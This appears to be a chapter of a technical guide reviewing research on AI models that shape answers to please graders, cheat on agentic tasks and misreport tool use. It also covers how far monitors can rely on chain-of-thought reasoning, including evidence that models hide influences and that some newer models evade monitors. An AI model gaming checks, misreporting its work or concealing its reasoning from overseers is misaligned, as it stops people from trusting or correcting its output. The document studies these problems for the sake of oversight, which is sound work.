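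Højmark and colleagues also tested what happens when the prompt describes the checker, as a pipeline's prompt does. In single-reply Python tasks, they stated in the prompt which style the grader preferred and which style users preferred. When this statement was in the user's message, the late version of o3 favoured the grader over users by 69 points, and the early version by 56. GPT-5.5, a released model with safety training, favoured the grader by 17 points. It did so more clearly when the statement was in the developer's instructions, where a pipeline would normally put it. Some of that may be ordinary obedience, since a developer who mentions the grader's preferred style probably wants that style.

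The prompt version is also sensitive to small changes in wording. Adding a one-line hint to the user's message changed GPT-5.5's gaps from 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour to 9 and 5 points against it. The model sometimes treated the stated preference as a trap and deliberately chose the other style. A developer running a swap test should therefore describe each checker in the words the pipeline would use, without an obvious conflict that might look like an exam question.

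In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing an ordinary pipeline step. They asked three models to label the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, and changed only one sentence in the instructions, so the correct labels stayed the same. In that sentence, they told the models either that low scores would cause the model that wrote the responses to be retrained or permanently shut down, or that high scores would cause it to be released to millions of users.

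The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest shift came from a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek's R1. It labeled 33.1 percent of subtly harmful responses "unsafe", but only 23.3 percent when the instructions mentioned release. The difference is about 15 responses out of 150, and this judge ran with some randomness, so a few labels would have changed anyway. Two plain models shifted by up to 6.0 and 7.3 points on the same responses, so the effect doesn't depend on long reasoning. On openly harmful responses, the shifts were smaller and went in both directions.

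This experiment shows that information irrelevant to the correct label can change the label a judge gives. It is not quite a test of answer shaping, because the sentence described what would happen to another model and did not mention who would check the judge. All three judges are old by current standards.

OpenAI ran a related comparison using two versions of a question-answering task with the same questions. In the first version, it told the model that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the second, that a score below the threshold would. During o3's training, reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the first version, where a low score had an advantage.

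### How often models cheat on longer tasks

Other researchers count how often models break the rules of a task to get a better result. They don't vary the checker, as a swap test would, but they cover more recent models and more realistic work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models carry out cyberattacks in simulated environments, where the goal is to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. All five models tested tried to cheat, though no prompt suggested it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1 percent of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus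 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI treats these figures as lower bounds, because the model that searched the transcripts may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which suggests to AISI that training methods matter more than raw ability. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often said the rules had allowed it. A pipeline that asks the model whether it followed the rules would therefore miss many violations.

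Cheating can make a measurement useless. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of human work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR counts the runs with cheating.

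| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If an automatic checker had accepted these runs, the model would have looked more than twenty times as capable as it does under METR's usual method. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. A pipeline whose checker accepts answers shaped to pass it also overstates its success rate, and usually no team is reading the transcripts.

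Newer models differ widely in how often they exploit a loophole instead of doing the task. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published a tracker that measures this rate for agents across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of all, and 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports much higher rates for Grok 4.7, at 50.9 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 percent.

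Gray Swan argues that even low rates add up, because agents encounter such opportunities many times a day. At a rate of 0.8 percent, a pipeline with ten opportunities a day would have an incident about every 12 days. At 62.8 percent, it would have about six a day. Few pipelines have that many opportunities, but switching between two well-known models could still change the risk by a factor of almost eighty.

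The rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate of any model, 11 percent, on CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety introduced in October 2026. The next-best model was at 39 percent and Grok at 78 percent. On Gray Swan's tracker, four OpenAI models did better than Opus 5.5. Both rankings show large differences between models, but a developer can't assume that a model's rate on either test will hold for a different task.

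### Strategy, habit or misunderstanding

Words like "cheating" and "strategic" suggest a plan, and some critics think this reads too much into the behaviour. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes OpenAI's interpretation of its metagaming transcripts. The behaviour could instead come from misunderstanding the rules or from repeating a habit that earned high scores in training. AISI considers a misunderstanding possible when models describe forbidden actions as allowed.

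Some of the evidence supports the critics. If a judge weighed the consequences of its labels, it should have become stricter when a good score meant releasing a model to millions of people. Gupta and colleagues expected this, but their judges mostly became more lenient. That looks more like a general tendency to avoid bad marks than a weighing of consequences.

Answer shaping, as defined here, doesn't require the model to have a plan. The swap test compares answers, and a fee the bank never charged causes the same trouble in the accounts whatever led the model to report it. Evaluators take a similar position. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive. The US standards agency NIST judges whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, and doesn't try to determine what the model understood.

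The remedy depends on the cause. If the model misunderstood the task, clearer instructions should help. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can reduce cheating, and METR believes the wording of a task influences how often models cheat. If the cause is a fixed habit, a developer can learn to recognise it and write a check for it. A model that works out what each new checker will accept is harder to deal with, because a stricter rule may only change what it writes.

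The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b is the best evidence for this more general tendency. Its training rewarded it for passing coding tests, but it also became far more responsive to a grader's preferences in programming style. Those preferences had nothing to do with the tricks it had learned, so a fixed habit wouldn't explain the change. The weaker result for Kimi K2.5 suggests that such training doesn't always have this effect.

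### From agent tasks to single calls

Most of the high rates come from agents that work for a long time with files, programs and network access. In a single call to `reconcile` without tools, the model cannot look for the checker's code or interfere with it, so most of what AISI and METR counted would be impossible. A call is more like those agents' runs if the provider gives the model a container, but the container does not normally hold the pipeline's checker.

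Models also seldom reason about graders in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01 percent of sampled employee conversations with its coding agent Codex and about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT replies. In formal evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about graders slightly more than GPT-5.5, especially when given impossible coding tasks. But the rate was "vanishingly low" when OpenAI simulated the model's deployment with real conversations.

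These low rates are reassuring about chat, where no checker accepts or rejects each reply. A pipeline step with a strict schema, stated rules and rejection messages has more in common with a test. In the cases where models reasoned most about graders or misbehaved most, an honest answer would have failed, and that can easily happen in a pipeline too. OpenAI's coding task was impossible, and the late version of o3 couldn't finish its work without breaking a promise. A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible, and a model tried so persistently to get around the error that it set off a security alert. The rule that every difference must have a cause puts `reconcile` in the same position. Accepting "unexplained" as a cause would remove the pressure, but it would also make it easy for the model to skip looking for the fee.

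Direct evidence on single calls is scarce. Højmark and colleagues found shifts in short programming tasks, and Gupta and colleagues found them in judges. Neither group tested extraction or routing steps, so their results don't show how large the effect would be there.

A developer can measure whether a rule in the prompt leads to more wrong answers that pass the check at a particular step. For `reconcile`, the test would need accounts with known answers, including some with gaps that the records can't explain. Half the calls would use the prompt with the rule about causes, and half would use the prompt without it. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 15 percent in wrong answers that pass, the developer would need about 140 calls with each prompt. All 280 calls would cost about $43 at the invented prices from the earlier timeout example.

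## What the written reasoning reveals and what it leaves out

A swap test on `reconcile` takes hundreds of calls. Reading the chain of thought could answer the same question in one run, if the model had written "the rule requires a cause, so I'll call the gap a fee". It might also show whether the model really recomputed a figure by hand. Both uses require that the developer can see the text and that the text contains whatever led to the answer.

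### Five conditions for learning from the reasoning

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists the conditions that must hold before anyone can oversee a model by reading its reasoning. The paper is about harmful behaviour by powerful agents, but the conditions also apply to a bookkeeping step. The table quotes the conditions, using "CoT" for chain of thought and "monitor" for the person or program that reads it. The examples of what could go wrong in `reconcile` are invented.

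| Condition | How it could fail in `reconcile` |
|---|---|
| "The CoT must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning" | The model finds the missing 15.00 without writing any steps |
| "The CoT must be in readable human language" | The model matches the payments in a shorthand that no bookkeeper can follow |
| "The CoT must be faithful" | The checker's rule leads the model to report a fee, but it writes only about typical bank charges |
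| "The monitor must catch harmful behavior" | The model writes that the fee is a guess, and the monitor lets it pass |
| "CoT must add value over action-only monitoring" | Ordinary code finds the same error from the two records |

Davies and Bearman don't claim the list is complete, though every failure they found in the research literature breaks at least one condition. They treat every condition as necessary, so even a good monitor doesn't help if the model writes nothing down.

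Unreadable reasoning is easy to notice. When OpenAI reported on a case of misbehaving agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own reasoning, presumably because the original was hard to read. Davies and Bearman propose scoring readability from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), but this score doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct or faithful.

### Who can read the reasoning

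A company that runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own servers can read every token the model writes. Hosted models usually reveal less. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) compared OpenAI's models with outside ones that gave access to their full reasoning: Kimi K2 Thinking, a small DeepSeek model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was by then ten months old.

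Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now generally get at most a summary of the model's reasoning. The provider may also return the reasoning itself as encrypted data, which the pipeline cannot read but can store and send back with its next request so that the model can continue from its earlier work.

A summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning text because, besides lacking whatever the model left out, it may drop something the model included. If the reasoning behind `reconcile` contains one sentence about the checker's rule among 3,000 words about matching payments, a sensible summary could easily omit that sentence.

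Providers have reasons to withhold the text. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model keeps out of its answer. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, rather than to every customer. Several developers have already given METR raw reasoning for a pilot risk assessment, and Google DeepMind says it may grant similar access for specific safety questions.

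Even such access can come with conditions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process its models' full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. In practice, the operator of an ordinary pipeline chooses between a hosted model whose reasoning they mostly can't read and an open-weight model whose reasoning they can.

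### Faithfulness, monitorability and controllability

Researchers measure several properties of written reasoning, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the chain of thought states the considerations that produced the answer. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can infer properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning, actions and outputs. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes among these properties whether the system is working as intended. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict such properties, so a better monitor can raise it without changing the model. *Controllability* is a model's ability to alter its chain of thought on instruction while still solving the task.

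Suppose the model writes that it can't tell a bank fee from an underpayment, and that it will report a fee because the rule requires a cause. It doesn't mention that an example in the prompt contained a bank fee, which also influenced the choice. This reasoning is only partly faithful, but a reader can see that the fee is a guess. A completely faithful account in unreadable shorthand would be less useful. Controllability is a separate property, because a model might be able to keep the word "fee" out of its reasoning when asked but never have done so unasked.

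Davies and Bearman describe three ways reasoning can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer as soon as it has read the prompt, then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing more tokens allows, but the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice or order of words, which is called steganography.

No single test detects all of these. To check for after-the-fact justification, researchers plant a cue that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. To check for hidden information, they reword the reasoning and see whether the model then does worse. They can also alter the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it. With an open-weight model, a developer could try this on `reconcile` by changing 15.00 to 25.00 halfway through the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the model still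 returns 15.00 without mentioning the change, the written subtraction probably wasn't the only source of the figure. A customer who receives only a summary or an encrypted block can't run this test.

### Hints that went unmentioned

In April 2025, Anthropic published an experiment much like the swap test, with a hint in place of the checker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. *Reasoning for No Reason* explains that another Claude model then searched the chain of thought for any reference to the hint.

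One of the six kinds of hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another presented the correct answer as something the model could see after gaining unauthorised access to the system. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and R1 did so 39 percent of the time. For the more troubling hints, such as unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent.

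Reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting hints to save space. Anthropic then trained Claude to make better use of its reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems. Claude mentioned the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

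In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99 percent of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned doing this in less than 2 percent of cases. They often made up a justification instead. In Anthropic's example, a medical question asks which of four things increases cancer risk, and a hint points to fish. The model writes at length about why fish is correct and never mentions the hint.

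These rates probably don't carry over directly to other tasks. Anthropic points out that the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and an influence might be harder to leave out when a model has to work through a long problem. The test is also strict, because it counts an explanation as faithful only if it names the hint. Exame reports that Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that failed this test.

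In a pipeline, if the checker's rule steers the model towards evidence for a fee, the written steps may be a fair record of how it reached that answer. But if they don't mention the rule, a reader can't tell that the model would have reported "unexplained" without it.

### How much a monitor gains from the reasoning

OpenAI published a much broader set of tests in December 2025, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They measured how well a monitor, itself a language model, could identify what another model had done. In some tests, OpenAI changed something in the task and checked whether the monitor could work out why the model's behaviour had changed. Others used problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs one of a few theorems, and the monitor had to identify which steps the model had taken. In a third group, the monitor had to detect properties such as cheating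 on a coding task, which OpenAI could verify independently.

A monitor can catch every bad run by flagging everything, so its score has to include false alarms. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the tests, use a measure that multiplies two rates:

```
score = share of bad runs flagged × share of good runs left alone
```

A monitor that flags every run catches all the bad runs but passes none of the good ones, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that catches 80 percent of bad runs and passes 90 percent of good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

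In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those given only actions and final outputs. OpenAI called most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable, but there were exceptions, including one test of sycophancy in which monitorability was very low.

This result is consistent with Anthropic's, because a model can leave most hints out of its reasoning and still reveal more there than in its answer. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so even a 25 percent chance of learning about the hint from the reasoning is an improvement.

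Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model at high reasoning effort could match a larger one at low effort while revealing more of its work, but it needed more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. Reasoning is therefore likely to be least informative in the pipeline steps that OpenAI suggests running at low effort, such as extraction and routing.

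Monitors also did better when OpenAI asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, and kept the earlier reasoning in the conversation. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply, without the reasoning behind it. A pipeline that calls a hosted model usually gets only the reply.

Written reasoning has also been useful outside tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators used the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct what had happened, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI has said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

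### Following instructions about the reasoning

A monitor's results depend on the model not rewriting its reasoning for the reader. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported how well models could alter their reasoning when asked. OpenAI and outside researchers gave models ordinary test problems, each with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid a word closely related to the problem. The score was the share of runs in which the model followed the instruction.

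Models were far worse at following instructions about their reasoning than similar instructions about their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 2.7 percent of runs when the instruction was about its reasoning and 61.9 percent when it was about its output. None of the current leading models scored above 15.4 percent on reasoning, although The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives 36.1 percent for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

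The models had usually understood the instruction. The Decoder describes a run in which GPT-5.2 was supposed to avoid the word "XOR". It used the word, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times.

Control became harder as the reasoning got longer. It also became harder with more reinforcement learning, at least for one small open model, whose score fell more than tenfold during training on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores by at most four percentage points.

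OpenAI acknowledged that avoiding a word is only a proxy for hiding a motive. A model that can't write in lowercase might still be able to leave out an awkward consideration, as the models in Anthropic's experiment often did without being told to. The low scores suggested that models are poor at deliberately disguising their reasoning, but they didn't show that the reasoning was complete.

### GPT-6 Astra

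The reassurance lasted about six months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 60.9 percent of runs with chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A chain of about a thousand tokens is well within the range a step like `reconcile` might produce.

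Astra was also harder to monitor. In its system card, which The Stack quotes, OpenAI explains that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when it misbehaves. OpenAI's monitors caught less when it instructed Astra to evade them, though it saw no sign of steganography and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

The size of the change varies by company. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic measured only a slight increase in controllability for Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro at comparable lengths, although it described Argon as harder to monitor than its past models. Each company runs its own tests, so these statements are hard to compare.

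AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor as weakening. But according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that recent models still struggle to keep specified content out of their reasoning when it runs to tens of thousands of words. In these tests, AISI explicitly told the models to leave the content out, and it has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

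### Solving problems without written steps

A model that doesn't need its chain of thought can leave it almost empty without hiding anything. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve with no written working. 凤凰网 reports that the limit was problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's tests, that some of the changes were faster than they had expected.

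An independent team reached a similar figure with a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task that Astra can solve half the time without written reasoning at between 8 minutes and an hour of human work, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the test set. The team had earlier expected models to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

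A bookkeeper might need less than 40 minutes to do a month's accounts for a small company. The 40-minute figure makes the first of the five conditions doubtful for many short pipeline steps, even when the provider returns the full text. It doesn't show that Astra could do `reconcile` without writing anything, because bookkeeping isn't competition mathematics.

One suspected cause is a design called *recurrent depth*. A language model normally passes each token through a stack of layers once, with each layer transforming the previous layer's output. With recurrent depth, the model repeats some of those layers before it chooses the next token. According to Fortune (2026), this makes models more efficient, but part of their reasoning never appears in natural language. News reports said that Astra uses this design, but OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed it.

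Raschka argues that reusing layers doesn't itself suppress written reasoning. It adds hidden calculation before each token, so the model may need fewer written steps, but making the model larger would have the same effect. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to the reports that the depth of computation in Astra and OpenAI's other leading models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

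Suppose a model has 100 layers. Without written reasoning, it can do at most 100 layers of calculation in sequence before the first word of its answer, or 200 if it runs through all of them twice. If it first writes 1,000 tokens, each of which can depend on the ones before, the sequence can be up to 100,000 layers long. So even if the model runs through its layers twice, any calculation that needs thousands of steps in a row would still have to pass through the written text.

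The reply doesn't explain why Astra can do so much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, though. In a study for OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps, but so does better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The better a model was at prediction after this stage, the more it could do without writing out its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. If the link holds, companies will lose some monitorability by improving pretraining, as they have always done.

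Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, although it reduced controllability in the March study. The March result came from a small model trained only on mathematics, so it may have been a poor guide to how large models develop. Wang and colleagues caution that both of their measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability. Инк reports that the more controllable models were no better at getting past monitors in separate tests.

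The trend may also be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. For example, a chain of thought that contains the subtraction helps a reader predict whether `reconcile` will report 15.00 or 0.00, while one that only reads "let me match the entries" does not. The extra training improved monitorability in three models where it had declined. But a justification written after the model has reached its answer can also predict that answer, so this reward alone doesn't make reasoning faithful.

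### When reading makes the monitor worse

A plausible explanation in a model's written reasoning can lead a monitor to dismiss a correct suspicion. Exame describes a security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of runs where GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning.

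That is the opposite of what OpenAI found in December 2025. OpenAI hasn't said how many records the comparison included or why the monitor did worse, so the result may be narrow. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

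The same could happen in a bookkeeping pipeline. A monitor that sees only the records and the result might flag the 15.00 fee as unexplained. If it also reads three well-written paragraphs of reasoning about how banks deduct fees from combined deposits, it may accept the fee, although they contain no evidence that this bank charged one. Running the monitor with and without the reasoning, on accounts with known answers, would show whether this happens at a particular step.

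### When the reasoning would expose an invented calculation

Suppose `reconcile` again reports "recomputed with the calculator" when no calculator ran, and the operator can read the full text. How much the operator learns depends on what the model wrote.

| In the chain of thought | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| "There's no calculator here, but I'll say I used one" | The report is false, and the model had the information to avoid it |
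| The subtraction, written out by hand | The figure has a visible source, which isn't a calculator |
| "Calculator result: 15.00" | Nothing certain: the model could have copied a real result or made one up |
| Nothing about a calculation | Nothing certain |

Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's false reports resembled the first row, and a monitor with access to the reasoning could have caught the mismatch immediately.

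The third row is harder because the model also writes the chain of thought, and a model that can invent a tool result in its answer can invent one in its reasoning. An execution record shows whether a claim about a tool is true, and searching it takes less time than reading thousands of tokens of reasoning. Where a record exists, reading the reasoning is the wrong way to check such claims.

No such record exists for the claim "recomputed by hand". If the reasoning contains a second subtraction, the claim has some support, although the model may have copied the first result without checking it. A developer with an open-weight model could test this by changing the first result in the text and seeing whether the model corrects it in the second subtraction. If the reasoning contains no second subtraction, the claim is doubtful, but the model could in principle have checked the figure without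 writing the step down, which a reader can't confirm or rule out.

### When the reasoning would expose a shaped answer

The fee is a different problem, because no log would show why the model chose it. The model might write that the records don't settle the question and that it needs a cause to pass the check. Or it might write only that banks often charge fees and that 15.00 is a typical amount. Anthropic's experiments suggest that this second kind of reasoning could be common, and in AISI's study of cheating, the reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

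In an invented example, a developer runs the swap test from the previous section on accounts where the gap has no known cause, with 140 calls for each prompt. The model reports a fee in 42 calls without the rule and in 98 calls with it, so the rule accounts for about 56 fees. If the model acknowledged the rule's influence as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints, the reasoning would reveal it in about 14 of those 56 calls. In the other 42, a reader would see what looked like ordinary bookkeeping, with no sign of the rule's influence.

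Searching the reasoning for any mention of the rule would catch more shaped answers, but it could also flag many honest ones, because the rule is in the prompt and a model may well repeat it while doing honest work. If such a search flagged 90 percent of shaped answers but passed only 20 percent of honest ones, its score on OpenAI's measure would be 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A monitor could instead look for cases where the model writes in its reasoning that the records don't show the cause, then gives a definite cause in its answer. This monitor might flag only 60 percent of shaped answers but pass 95 percent of honest ones. It would score 0.57 and send far fewer honest answers to a person for review.

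The swap test can show that the rule produces dozens of unsupported fees, but not which of the 98 they are. Reading the reasoning can identify individual cases when the model has written down its reason, so a clear admission is worth acting on. The absence of one is weak evidence that the answer is sound, particularly when the operator has only a summary or the step runs at low effort.

Davies and Bearman warn that penalising the content of the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing what it does, and OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought for a related reason. A company that trains its own model on bookkeeping examples would run this risk if it also penalised any reasoning that mentions the checker. The sentence "the rule wants a cause" might disappear from the reasoning while the fee stayed in the accounts.

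## Whether the separation survives: the argument and its premises

In a workflow, `reconcile` looks like a tool. Code decides when to call it and what to do with the result, and the model never chooses the next step. The evidence so far supports an argument against calling it one on those grounds:

1. In the strict sense, a component is a tool only if a pipeline can rely on it through its interface alone.
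2. A reasoning call makes choices that the interface does not fix, such as which method to use, how much effort to spend and what to report.
3. The pipeline's checks see the output and not those choices.
4. Reading the chain of thought does not close the gap.

It follows that a component isn't a tool merely because the pipeline calls it like one. This doesn't show that `reconcile` has aims of its own, or give anyone a reason to stop using it. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the hidden choices affect something the pipeline relies on. If the model only chose between two ways of adding up the same column, nobody would need to know which one it used. The invented calculator and the unsupported bank fee are evidence for this premise, because in both cases the model's choice changed what the pipeline received.

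### Solvers also search

People call a SAT solver a tool even though it makes choices that its interface doesn't fix. Similarly, a sorting function's documentation, rather than its declared type, specifies that the output will be sorted.

The word "interface" should therefore cover documented guarantees as well as types. A solver still qualifies, because its answer meets an exact specification however it finds it. Approximate methods can qualify too. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2012 essay *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* mentions weighted A*, a route-planning method that saves time by accepting a route that may not be the best but is guaranteed to be within a known factor of it. If the factor is 1.2 and the best route takes 50 minutes, the driver gets one that takes at most 60.

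There is no comparable limit on how far the cause that `reconcile` reports can be from the true one. A good record on past accounts helps, but it was obtained with one prompt and one checker, and the swap tests found that answers can change with the checker. Despite the objection, the requirement that a tool be reliable through its interface still holds, in a form that solvers can meet.

### A call without tools can only return a value

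A call without tools returns three fields, however freely the model deliberates. It can't move money or delete the ledger, so its choices might seem to affect nothing outside the call.

This is true of direct effects, but the pipeline acts on the value, as when it books the unsupported fee. How much harm a value can do depends on how many values the type allows and what the following code does with them. A field that sends an email to one of two queues can do little harm, while a free-text field that a later model reads as instructions can do a great deal. So a developer has to look at the rest of the pipeline to find out whether the choices inside a call are harmless. If the provider runs tools during the call, the objection fails even for direct effects.

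### Many outputs can be checked outright

If code can verify that an output is correct, it doesn't matter how the model produced it. This objection holds for every field where such a check exists. The pipeline can recompute `difference` from the two records, so for that field it can treat the model like a solver.

This doesn't make the other fields reliable, because the two records can't confirm `method` and may not contain the cause of the gap. So a developer has to decide field by field, which a single label for the whole component hides. The claim that checks miss the model's choices isn't always true, but it holds for any step with at least one field that code can't verify.

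### Partial evidence can be enough

Few businesses demand certainty. Suppose a support desk's routing step sends 2 percent of emails to the wrong department, and each mistake costs 10 cents of someone's time. Over 10,000 emails, that comes to $20, and having a second model read the reasoning behind every decision could easily cost more. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes checks that developers can make more or less strict depending on the stakes. A trading bot can block any reply that contradicts its records, while a general assistant can deliver the reply with a warning.

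That is a good reason to use a component even though the gap remains. But a developer who accepts a 2 percent error rate has found that the errors are tolerable, not that the interface accounts for them. This matters when someone reuses the step. If the same routing call later decides which customers get refunds, its type stays the same, but the evidence that justified using it to sort email is no longer sufficient.

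### A visible agent is still not a function

A complete, readable and perfectly faithful chain of thought would have none of the defects described in the previous section. It would let the operator see every choice the model made, but the model would still be making those choices. Similarly, a bookkeeper who writes down every thought is easier to supervise than one who doesn't but, unlike a calculator, may still approach a similar gap differently next month.

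In the terms of the function assumption, a perfect chain of thought reveals *z* for one run. It doesn't determine *z* for the next run, limit what that run costs, or make the answer independent of the checker. It helps someone decide whether to accept the current run's result, but only if they read it.

In a pipeline with thousands of calls, the reader is usually another model. The code sends it the reasoning and gets back a typed answer, perhaps `suspicious: true`. This is another component call, often to a model whose own reasoning determines what it examines and how carefully, so the question about `reconcile` also applies to its reader. The same question would apply to a third model added to read the second one's reasoning.

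Results from model judges vary a lot with such choices. Gurram compared them with the majority verdict of three human annotators, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, agreement ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, and rewording the prompt could change a single judge's agreement by 0.23 to 0.39. These figures show that a typed verdict can depend heavily on the judge and the prompt wording, which its type doesn't specify. They don't measure how well a model reads a chain of thought, because these judges read answers rather than reasoning and the annotators also made mistakes.

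The chain of readers ends at a check that needs no reader, such as a subtraction in code or a look at a log. A model that reads reasoning can also be useful before that point, if the developer has measured its errors on known cases and it doesn't miss the same errors as the model it checks. It adds evidence about individual results, but it can't turn `reconcile` into a tool.

### The dispute over "tool AI"

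Yudkowsky's essay was part of an older argument about whether advanced AI would be safer as a tool. In 2012 Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. It criticised the institute, which worked on the dangers of future AI, for neglecting this option. His model for such a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it or not.

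On Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both calculate which action would score highest, given the data they have. A tool then explains that action to a person, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software, so they could build a very intelligent program without the instruction to execute. Karnofsky expected such a program to show its reasoning transparently and have no reason to mislead anyone. It could request any more data it needed, or perhaps get it using a short list of safe actions fixed in advance.

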